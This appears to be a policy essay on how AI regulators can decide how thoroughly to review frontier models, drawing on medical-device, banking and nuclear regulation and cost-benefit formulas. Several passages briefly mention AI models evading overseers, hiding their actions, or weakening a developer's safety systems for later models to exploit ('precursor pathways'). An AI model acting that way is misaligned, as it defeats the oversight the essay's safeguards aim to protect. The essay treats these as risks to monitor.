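Capability tests give the most direct evidence of what a model can do, and developers already use them to decide which safeguards a model needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies published by that December. The developers set these thresholds and run most of the tests. California's law and the EU Code of Practice both let developers choose the thresholds, although the Code requires them to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached.

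Companies also measure danger against different baselines. In the policies that METR compared, OpenAI measured a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's lowest grade included models that gave only publicly available information. As more capable models go on sale, the same answer from a model could drop to Microsoft's lowest grade while keeping its place on OpenAI's scale, even though it would help a terrorist just as much.

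A developer can get a low score by choosing easy tests, prompting the model badly or testing an early version, and it may do any of these innocently. It may also rely on one result for too long. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which says that if a model stays below Google DeepMind's alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next scheduled test are below it too.

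Using a test result to set the depth of review is circular, even if the test is run honestly and carefully. A model with a low score gets a light review, but that score is often the main evidence in its safety case and the claim that most needs checking. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test detects seven of them with no false alarms. The regulator reviews those seven thoroughly and approves the other 93 after a quick look. The three dangerous models that the test missed are among the 93, so none of them gets a thorough review.

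The regulator can avoid this by rating severity without using the test result. The claim that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon is critical even if the model failed every test of that ability. The result affects only how likely the claim is to be false, and the regulator should give it weight only after checking how the developer obtained it. By this standard, the safety case for nearly every frontier model depends on some critical claims, so severity is more useful for sorting the claims within a safety case than for sorting models.

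Google DeepMind's outside reviewers made this kind of rating without testing the model. They used a scheme from the car industry that combines the severity of a harm, people's exposure to it and their ability to control it. The safety case concerned severe harm. Exposure could be high if all of Google used the model, and control was uncertain because the model might get around its overseers. The reviewers concluded that the case was probably highly critical and called for correspondingly rigorous engineering. Google DeepMind had not published its own rating for comparison.

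### Likeness to an accepted medical device

A regulator can also ask whether a product resembles one already on the market. The FDA's 510(k) clearance route for medical devices works this way. The maker names an existing device, called the "predicate", and shows that the new device has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different safety questions. The maker usually doesn't need to run a clinical trial.

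The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and the chain can go back to products sold before the current system began in 1976. In 2005 the FDA cleared a metal-on-metal hip implant, DePuy's ASR XL, without a clinical trial. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

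Jonathan Dubin and colleagues (2021) found that companies recalled a larger share of fully approved devices than of those cleared through 510(k), as one might expect, since fully approved devices are the riskiest kind. Raw recall counts can mislead because the FDA clears thousands of devices a year and fully approves only dozens. Of the 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA considered most dangerous, Diana Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) found that 80 involved devices cleared through 510(k) and 21 involved devices with full approval.

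A study by Kushal Kadakia and colleagues (2023) gives more direct evidence about chains of comparison. Cleared devices were about six times as likely to have a recall of the most serious kind if their predicates had also had one. Some of that difference may exist because certain types of device are hard to make safely, but we would also expect such a difference if makers copied faults along with designs.

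### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a similar route. For each systemic risk, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm,
- the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, ignoring minor increases that add no material risk,
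- it knows of no other difference or reason to believe that the new model is materially riskier.

The developer can then release the new model without an independent external evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer may not have to publish a summary of its report on the model either. The developer makes the comparison itself, but must leave a margin for uncertainty.

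The reference model must have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. In either case, the developer must know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Models from before July 2025 can therefore serve as the standard without having gone through the full assessment, much like medical devices from before 1976.

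The Code also has an exemption for security. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a developer has no security duties for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This makes sense when the downloadable model is better at everything, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weaker one. But a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous task.

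Small accepted differences can add up over several releases. In this example, the first model completes 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, the regulator would want a full review at 60%, and each release scores 5% higher than the one before:

| Release | Calculation | Dangerous tasks completed | Increase since the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | | 40% | |
| 3rd update | 40 × 1.05³ | 46% | 5% |
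| 6th update | 40 × 1.05⁶ | 54% | 5% |
| 9th update | 40 × 1.05⁹ | 62% | 5% |

If everyone treats a 5% increase as minor and compares each model only with the previous one, the ninth update passes 60% without an outside evaluation.

The Code may prevent this, because a newer model must complete the full assessment before it can serve as a reference. But a developer could argue that a model excused from the outside evaluation under the Code has still completed the assessment, and the Code doesn't clearly rule this out. A safer rule would compare every new model with the last one that outsiders evaluated. If the total increase since then were capped at 10%, the second 5% update would need a full review, because two 5% increases compound to 10.25%.

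The AI Office can ask developers to justify such comparisons. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some covered independent external evaluations.

### How a threshold delayed scrutiny of Silicon Valley Bank

A threshold can delay scrutiny even when everyone knows the figure it depends on. Before 2018, American banks with more than $50 billion in assets automatically faced stricter rules from the Federal Reserve. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked the Senate in 2015 to raise that threshold and said banks like his posed no systemic risk. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018 but let the Fed apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed chose fairly light rules for most banks between those two figures.

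Silicon Valley Bank then grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. The Fed moved it to the team that supervises large banks in 2021, but the rules gave banks time to adjust, and its first official stress test was not due until 2024. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. That weekend the government declared a systemic risk so that it could protect all the bank's depositors.

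The Fed's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) estimated that, under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Those rules would have obliged the bank to close the gap or given supervisors a clear breach to act on.

The threshold explains only part of the failure. In late 2021, supervisors found serious weaknesses in the bank's plans for a run on deposits, but they were slow to force changes. The bank had 31 unresolved findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. When its own model showed too much risk from changes in interest rates, managers lowered the reported risk by changing the model's assumptions.

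The EU Code also has a grace period. If a reference model turns out not to be safe, developers that relied on it have six months to find another or complete the assessment they skipped. A developer could release several more models in that time. Michael Barr, who led the Fed's review, wanted supervision to intensify at the right pace as a bank grows. For AI, this would mean starting the closer review when a developer plans a much larger model, before the model passes a threshold.

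### Safeguards against a low rating

A regulator can give every new frontier model a provisional high rating and make the developer argue for a lower one. The European compute threshold works roughly like this, because a developer whose model exceeds it has to ask for an exemption. The provisional rating can depend on facts the regulator can learn without testing the model, including how many people will use it, which tools it can control, who can stop it and whether the developer will publish the weights. The European Commission Code already lists most of these facts, but as things for the developer to consider.

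The reviewer should write down its own severity rating before it sees the developer's. People tend to stay close to the first number they hear, even when they know it is meaningless. In a small experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues (2006), German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine chose about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a three. Boeing's description of MCAS as a modification of an existing system may have had a similar effect on the FAA.

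Separate ratings also let a regulator measure bias. If developer and reviewer were equally likely to give the lower rating, the chance of the developer's being lower in at least 18 of 20 cases would be about 1 in 5,000. A regulator that saw such a pattern could correct for it or stop asking for the developer's rating.

Some low ratings will still be wrong, so the regulator should review a random sample of low-rated models as thoroughly as if they had been rated high. In the earlier example, 93 models had low ratings and three of them were dangerous. A sample of ten would have a 29% chance of including at least one of the three, and a sample of 30 would have a 69% chance. If a review found a dangerous model, the regulator could then recheck every model that passed the same test.

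Random checks can also discourage developers from deliberately rating their models too low, but only if the penalties are large. If a low rating saves a developer $5 million and the regulator checks ten of the 93 models, the penalty would have to exceed $46.5 million to make cheating unprofitable. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not be enough even if the regulator checked every model.

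The last safeguard is to fix in advance the events that reopen a rating. They should include

- a plan to publish the weights or let users retrain the model,
- new tools, lasting memory or control over other AI agents,
- a sharp rise in the number of users,
- a serious incident involving the model or a similar one,
- a fault in the test or reference model on which the rating depended.

Under the House of Representatives bill, the Commerce Department would write the criteria for a "substantial modification", which could include releasing weights or adding a feature. The EU Code lets developers choose many of their own trigger points but requires them to justify their choices.

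### The cost of over-rating

High provisional ratings will lead to unnecessary reviews of some harmless models. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff, or 432 person-months a year, when enforcement was about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If a thorough review takes five people four months, the unit could complete 21 a year with its staff doing nothing else. With tens of models above the threshold, it would have to rush reviews or make developers wait, and dangerous models might then get less attention than under a rougher sorting system.

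This is a good argument against reviewing every model thoroughly, but a much weaker one against high provisional ratings. Two people could spend two weeks on a first look at each model and lower the rating where the evidence allowed. For 40 models this would take about 40 person-months. The unit would then have time for 19 thorough reviews a year, two fewer than without the first look. Officials would make mistakes in the first look too, so the random checks should cover the models they downgraded.

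No AI regulator has published the data needed to compare these methods. To collect it, a regulator could rate every new model with each method, then randomly choose some models for thorough review by people who do not know the ratings. A useful method would give high ratings to most of the models in which reviewers found serious faults. If the low-rated models had as many faults as the others, the regulator should stop using that method to decide which models to check lightly. Finding no serious faults in ten low-rated models would be encouraging, but as many as 26% of all low-rated models could still have one, at 95% confidence.

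The regulator could use the same reviews to test the objection about wasted effort. It could record its likely decision on each model after the first look and compare it with its decision after the thorough review. If thorough reviews of models with high severity ratings almost never changed a decision or led to a new safeguard, the provisional ratings would be too high.

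## When closer review is worth the delay, and what irreversible harm changes

A thorough review has a cost even when it finds nothing wrong, because people go without the model while the reviewers work. A regulator can weigh that cost against the harm the review might prevent by extending the formula for choosing which claims to check first, with delay counted as part of the cost. Let

- *q* be the chance that the safety case is wrong and the model is in fact dangerous,
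- *d* the chance that a closer review discovers this,
- *L* the harm avoided by discovering it before release,
- *c* the cost of the review, including the delay.

Closer review is worthwhile when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Take some invented figures. If *q* is 2%, *d* is 50% and *L* is $10 billion, the review is worth $100 million. Suppose that it costs $1 million, roughly the price of a moderately deep audit, and delays the release by 30 days at $3 million a day. The total cost is $91 million, so the review is just worth it. With a possible harm of $1 billion, it would be worth only $10 million and the regulator should skip it. (The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at a little over $13 million, so $10 billion is equivalent to about 750 deaths.)

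*L* can be much smaller than the severity of the harm. If monitoring after release would catch the danger in time to avert 90% of the $10 billion, a review beforehand can save only the remaining $1 billion, and its value falls to $10 million again. A $2 billion harm that nobody could avert after release would justify twice as much review.

Reviewers will also block some safe models. If *f* is the chance that they block a model that is safe, and *B* is the benefit lost when they do, the condition becomes

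*q* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *B*.

With *B* at $500 million, a 1% chance of a wrongful refusal adds $4.9 million to the cost of review, which is still worth doing in the $10 billion case, but a 2% chance adds $9.8 million, which is enough to make it not worth doing. Mistakes cost less if reviewers ask for more evidence before they refuse. If a false alarm causes only 20 more days of delay, at a cost of $60 million, the review is still worth doing even if reviewers raise false alarms for 10% of safe models.

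### How long a review should last

A review can pass this test and still be too long. Reviewers usually find the obvious faults first, so each extra week tends to reveal less. Suppose that the chance of discovering a dangerous mistake is 30% after ten days, 43% after 20 and 50% after 30, with the other figures as before:

| Length of review | Cost | Net gain if *L* is $10 billion | Net gain if *L* is $100 billion |
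|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $31 million | $29 million | $569 million |
| 20 days | $61 million | $25 million | $799 million |
| 30 days | $91 million | $9 million | $909 million |

All three reviews are worth doing, but the shortest is best at $10 billion and the longest is best at $100 billion. A single waiting period for every model, such as the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for one narrow use, would be too long for some models and too short for others.

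The regulator also has to decide whose losses count. A developer will probably report its own lost sales as the cost of delay. Society loses less than that if customers can use a rival's model in the meantime, and more if the delayed model would do something valuable that no other product can.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists explained in the 1970s why an irreversible decision deserves extra caution, even from someone who doesn't particularly dislike risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of natural areas. An owner who preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, but an owner who clears it cannot bring it back. If the owner expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value, because the owner can still act on the new information.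 Economists call this quasi-option value. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that already sells access to a model and wants to publish its weights. Suppose that publication would bring benefits of $1 billion, including $300 million in the first six months. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous and that publishing it would cause $10 billion of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of

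$1,000 million − 0.05 × $10,000 million = $500 million,

so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour it. But suppose that six more months of watching customers use the model would show for certain whether it is dangerous. The developer could then publish only if the model was safe, which has an expected value of

0.95 × $700 million = $665 million.

Waiting is better by $165 million, even though it gives up the first six months of benefits.

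Waiting is worthwhile only if we learn something from it. If the six months revealed nothing, the developer would publish anyway and would have lost $300 million. OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise argues that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce our ignorance. In this example, the wait has to reveal at least 65% of dangerous models to be worthwhile.

Whether closer review is worth the delay also depends on whether the developer can reverse the release. Suppose the developer could offer the same benefits through its own servers, and that withdrawing a dangerous model after six months would avert 90% of the harm. Releasing the model at once would then be worth $915 million, far more than waiting. The model is just as likely to be dangerous and the potential harm is just as severe, but the developer can now withdraw it.

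A regulator that uses the rule *q* × *d* × *L* > *c* has already counted this option value and should not add it again. In the example, *q* is 5%, *d* is 100% and *c* is $300 million. *L* is $9.3 billion, because a developer that withholds a dangerous model avoids $10 billion of harm but gives up $700 million of later benefits. The left side of the rule exceeds the right by the same $165 million.

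The few attempts to measure option values suggest that they may be modest. The OECD cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary values correctly. An AI regulator would probably also gain more from better estimates of *q* and *L* than from a more refined theory of waiting.

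The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought this reasoning into the law of risk in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Because an option has a price, his argument supports paying something to keep the choice open, but not an unlimited amount.

Irreversibility alone is a weak reason for closer review, because every loss is irreversible in the sense that time does not run backwards. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes the loss of flexibility from the loss of something unique. Publishing a model's weights is a loss of flexibility even if no harm follows. The second kind includes any death the model causes, which the developer cannot undo by withdrawing the model. A model that its developer can switch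 off may therefore still do irreversible harm, and monitoring can only avert harm that has not yet happened.

### Delay can also be irreversible

Waiting can also cause permanent losses. If a model would help find a treatment sooner, delaying it for review could lead to deaths that the treatment would have prevented. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where waiting may avoid unrecoverable spending but also allows more irreversible warming.

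The rule accounts for this because *c* includes deaths caused by delay. Suppose a model would save ten lives a day. At $13 million per life, a 30-day delay would cost $3.9 billion, and the review would be worthwhile only if the possible harm exceeded about $390 billion. A regulator with good evidence of such a benefit could let hospitals use the model while continuing to review the general release.

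Drug regulation provides the best evidence on this trade-off. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency committed to faster decisions. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Drugs reviewed under the new system that later left the market for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. In money, Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

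On these estimates, speed was clearly worth it, although the life-years gained were converted from economic benefits rather than counted from patients who survived. The FDA also had more staff, so it could decide sooner without necessarily checking less.

Fast review seems riskier when it comes from deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that FDA decisions clustered just before the agency's review deadlines, and linked those approvals to more safety problems later. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, dispute that analysis. But Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern around the world that formal deadlines don't explain. Approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and drugs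 approved at those times are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths.

A rushed AI review could fail the cost-benefit test for the same reason. If haste lowered the chance of finding a mistake from 50% to 40%, the $10 billion review would be worth $80 million but still cost $91 million. Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* outlines two remedies: spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or putting some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval.

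The drug evidence supports faster review for products that a regulator can withdraw. The harm from bad approvals was limited partly because doctors stopped prescribing those drugs. Nobody could limit the harm from published model weights in that way, so the same ratio of benefits to harms may not hold for them.

### Excessive caution in British nuclear regulation

A regulator can also spend heavily to prevent very little harm. In 2025 the economist John Fingleton led a review of British nuclear regulation for the government. His report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, blames much of the excessive caution on a system that punishes failure and cannot reward success. Companies add to this caution because they fear that challenging a regulator would cause delays or damage their reputation. One company did not propose factory-built modules that could have saved substantial time and money. It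 assumed that the regulator would object, but the regulator said that nobody had asked.

Some of Fingleton's examples have costs attached:

- At the Winfrith nuclear site, a change of regulator led to the withdrawal of an approved plan for removing asbestos, after four years of progress. The operator had to obtain a second licence for the same work. The 12-month delay cost about £4 million, plus £4.5 million for postponing the next phase.
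- Inspectors challenged the position of the spent fuel pool in a reactor design that was already proven abroad. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. They eventually accepted the original design.
- The Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for less demanding earthquake controls on a new building. It succeeded, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

Fingleton also criticises ONR's target for the radiation that a plant in normal operation may give to anyone living nearby. It is 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain receives anyway. On the standard assumption that each sievert adds a 5% chance of death, this amounts to

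0.00002 × 5% = one in a million a year.

These examples mostly concern small harms, where *q* × *d* × *L* is low however carefully inspectors work. Fingleton accepts that some of ONR's other targets reflect the potential for large accidents. The examples are therefore good evidence against reviewing everything closely, but much weaker evidence against closely reviewing catastrophic risks.

One of Fingleton's proposals would also affect severe risks. He wants to replace the test of gross disproportion, under which a company may have to spend up to ten times the value of the harm it prevents, with a test of proportionality that takes account of the scale of the harm. If a regulator gave harm ten times the weight of the cost of review, even the review for a $1 billion harm would pass, because the review's $10 million value would count as $100 million, more than its $91 million cost. Without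 that weighting, the review would fail by a wide margin, so a regulator has to decide how much extra weight to give safety before it compares value with cost.

Critics doubt that regulation explains the delays. Responding to Fingleton's interim report, the ONR-NGO Forum's *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce* (2025) pointed to the technical complexity of nuclear plants, poor project management and over-ambitious political promises. It cited a survey in which 72% of ONR's stakeholders called the regulator proportionate and 9% disagreed. At sites where companies were building new reactors, 75% agreed and nobody disagreed. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, from CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists, objects that the final report relies on selective or extreme examples and that no environmental scientist sat on the panel. It argues that the real problem is a shortage of staff, skills and guidance.

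Fingleton's report does not directly cite the evidence behind its case studies, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they are typical. ONR's own survey is not decisive either, because companies reluctant to challenge ONR may also be reluctant to criticise it there. But both sides agree that regulators lack experienced people, and Fingleton adds that inexperience leads to overly cautious decisions. Adding expert reviewers could therefore speed up reviews and reduce wrongful refusals.

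ONR (2025) said it was ready to remove unnecessary burdens while maintaining rigorous standards. In March 2026, the UK government accepted Fingleton's assessment that the system was slow and overly cautious (*Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026).

### Keeping up with AI releases

AI developers release products far faster than nuclear companies do. Google DeepMind's outside reviewers spent about four person-months, over three months, on one safety case about a single risk. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Reviewing all four for that one risk would have taken 16 person-months, or about ten people working full-time for those seven weeks. At that rate, Google could have released about seven more models during one three-month review.

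But the reviewers worked only about one day a week. Eight people working full-time could do the same four person-months of work in about two weeks. At $25,000 per person-month, that work would cost $100,000, the same as 48 minutes of delay at $3 million a day. A regulator should therefore be willing to spend a lot on staff to save a few days, although extra reviewers cannot shorten every test or make the developer answer questions sooner.

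Reviewers can also start before the model is finished. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture in periodic deep assessments. Major changes would trigger further reviews, and automated monitoring would track what changes daily. If reviewers did 25 days of a 30-day review in advance, the cost would fall from $91 million to $16 million. The review would then be worthwhile for any harm above $1.6 billion, instead of $9.1 billion.

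### When nobody knows the odds

The rule's most serious weakness is that *q* is hardest to estimate where *L* is largest, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to infer the odds from a track record.

Regulators can instead work out how large *q* would have to be. Closer review is worthwhile when

*q* > *c* / (*d* × *L*).

For the 30-day review, this threshold is 1.8% if the harm would be $10 billion and about one in 5,500 if it would be $1 trillion. The regulator then only has to decide whether it can be confident that *q* is below the threshold. A model is not necessarily dangerous because the argument for its safety is weak, as METR's review of Anthropic's survey showed, but the regulator cannot rely on a weak argument to establish that *q* is as low as one in 5,500.

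This reasoning could justify almost any delay, because even a tiny, invented *q* is sufficient if *L* is large enough. The limit comes from *d*, since another month of review is worthwhile only if it makes reviewers more likely to discover a mistake. Once they have run out of useful tests, the regulator should stop reviewing and decide on the evidence it has, even if that means refusing.

### Four steps that differ in reversibility

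Before a model is available to everyone without restriction, its developer usually uses it internally, then gives access to selected customers, then sells access to the public through its own servers. Some developers also publish the weights.

The following invented example keeps *q* at 2%, *d* at 50%, the possible harm at $10 billion and the direct cost of review at $1 million. It changes only how much of the harm anyone could still prevent after the step and how much each day of delay costs.

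| Step | Share of the harm that someone could still avert | Value of review | Cost per day of delay | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 95% | $5 million | $1 million | 4 days |
| Access for selected customers | 90% | $10 million | $1 million | 9 days |
| Public access through servers | 70% | $30 million | $3 million | About 10 days |
| Publication of the weights | 0% | $100 million | $0.5 million | 198 days |

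The regulator can justify a much longer review before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can avert the harm afterwards. Customers also lose less from the delay if they can already use the model through the developer's servers. If the weights were the model's first release, the public would have no access during the review and would lose more from the same delay.

Once the weights are public, people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and run it where nobody monitors them. Publication also has lasting benefits, since researchers can study the model and companies can use it without sending their data to the developer. If an equally dangerous model is already free to download, *L* is small because refusing permission would prevent little harm.

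Giving the public access to a model through the developer's servers is only partly reversible. The developer can switch the model off, but cannot make a user forget instructions for a weapon or take back answers that a rival has used to train another model.

Internal use may also be harder to reverse than the table indicates. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes "precursor pathways", in which one model weakens a developer's safety systems and a later model exploits the damage. The developer could switch off the first model without noticing what it had changed. Of the first three steps, internal use of AI agents that help build the next model might deserve the longest review for this danger, though it would probably deserve the shortest when the danger is that a model helps people with weapons.

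### Staged permission

A regulator can approve a release in stages and require the developer to use each stage to gather evidence for the next. If 10,000 people use a model for a month and none of them seriously misuses it, the regulator can be 95% confident that the rate of serious misuse is below about three per 10,000 users a month. That rate would still allow up to 30,000 cases a month among 100 million users, but only 30 among 100,000. Evidence from a small trial can therefore support a moderate expansion much better than a release to everyone.

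The people in the trial also need to resemble later users. A trial with a developer's trusted partners may show how often the model makes dangerous mistakes, but few of those partners will try to build a weapon with it, so evidence about deliberate misuse has to come from red-teamers.

In 2019, OpenAI released the weights of its language model GPT-2 in stages. It published the smallest version in February, then two larger ones, and the full model in November after reporting that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model. The delay gave people time to study the smaller versions, but it could not keep the full model from the public once others knew how to build it. A regulator weighing a delay should therefore count only the harm it can prevent before an equivalent model appears elsewhere.

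### Expiry dates

A permission with an expiry date ends unless the developer shows that its safety case still holds, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that something has gone wrong. This is useful for AI because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

How often a permission should expire depends on the stakes. Suppose that each renewal costs *R*, that the chance of the safety case becoming wrong is *h* per month, and that an undetected fault causes harm of *H* per month until the next renewal. If permissions last *T* months and faults appear at random times, each fault lasts *T*/2 months on average. The total monthly cost is then approximately

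*R*/*T* + *h* × *H* × *T*/2,

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*R* / (*h* × *H*)).

If a renewal costs $2 million and *h* is 1%, permissions should last two months when a fault would cause $100 million of harm a month, and 20 months when it would cause $1 million a month. Harm 100 times as severe makes the best interval one-tenth as long. The formula assumes that each renewal finds any existing fault and that the model stays in use during the review.

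An expiry date has no practical effect on weights that the developer has already published.

### Stop conditions

Some faults are too dangerous to leave until the next renewal. A stop condition is an event, agreed in advance, that requires the developer to restrict or withdraw a model at once. Examples might be a monitor that fails for more than an hour, a new way around the safeguards that works on most weapons questions, or an AI agent caught hiding its actions.

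The safety case is a good source for these conditions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it, particularly because developers work to improve some of the abilities the case assumes the model lacks. If a developer argues that its model cannot complete a dangerous task, the first credible report that the model has completed it should suspend the permission.

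Each condition also needs a time limit and a person with the authority to act. A published condition would have let Anthropic and the Commerce Department prepare before the shutdown of Fable 5, and would have made a shutdown that did not meet the condition easier to dispute.

Stop conditions reduce the need for review before release only if someone notices the danger in time. Suppose that switching off a model would avert 90% of a $10 billion harm, but that monitors notice the danger early enough in only 60% of cases. Switching it off would then avert 54% of the harm on average, and a review before release would be worth $46 million. If the monitors always noticed in time, the review would be worth only $10 million. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January 2026 incident that involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so a regulator should test a developer's monitoring before relying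 on it, for example with unannounced drills in which testers imitate a dangerous event and time the response.

A model can also become harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. Withdrawing a new product may annoy a few thousand customers, but withdrawing it a year later could disrupt hospitals and banks, so officials might hesitate until much of the harm had happened. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep an older, accepted model ready to take over.
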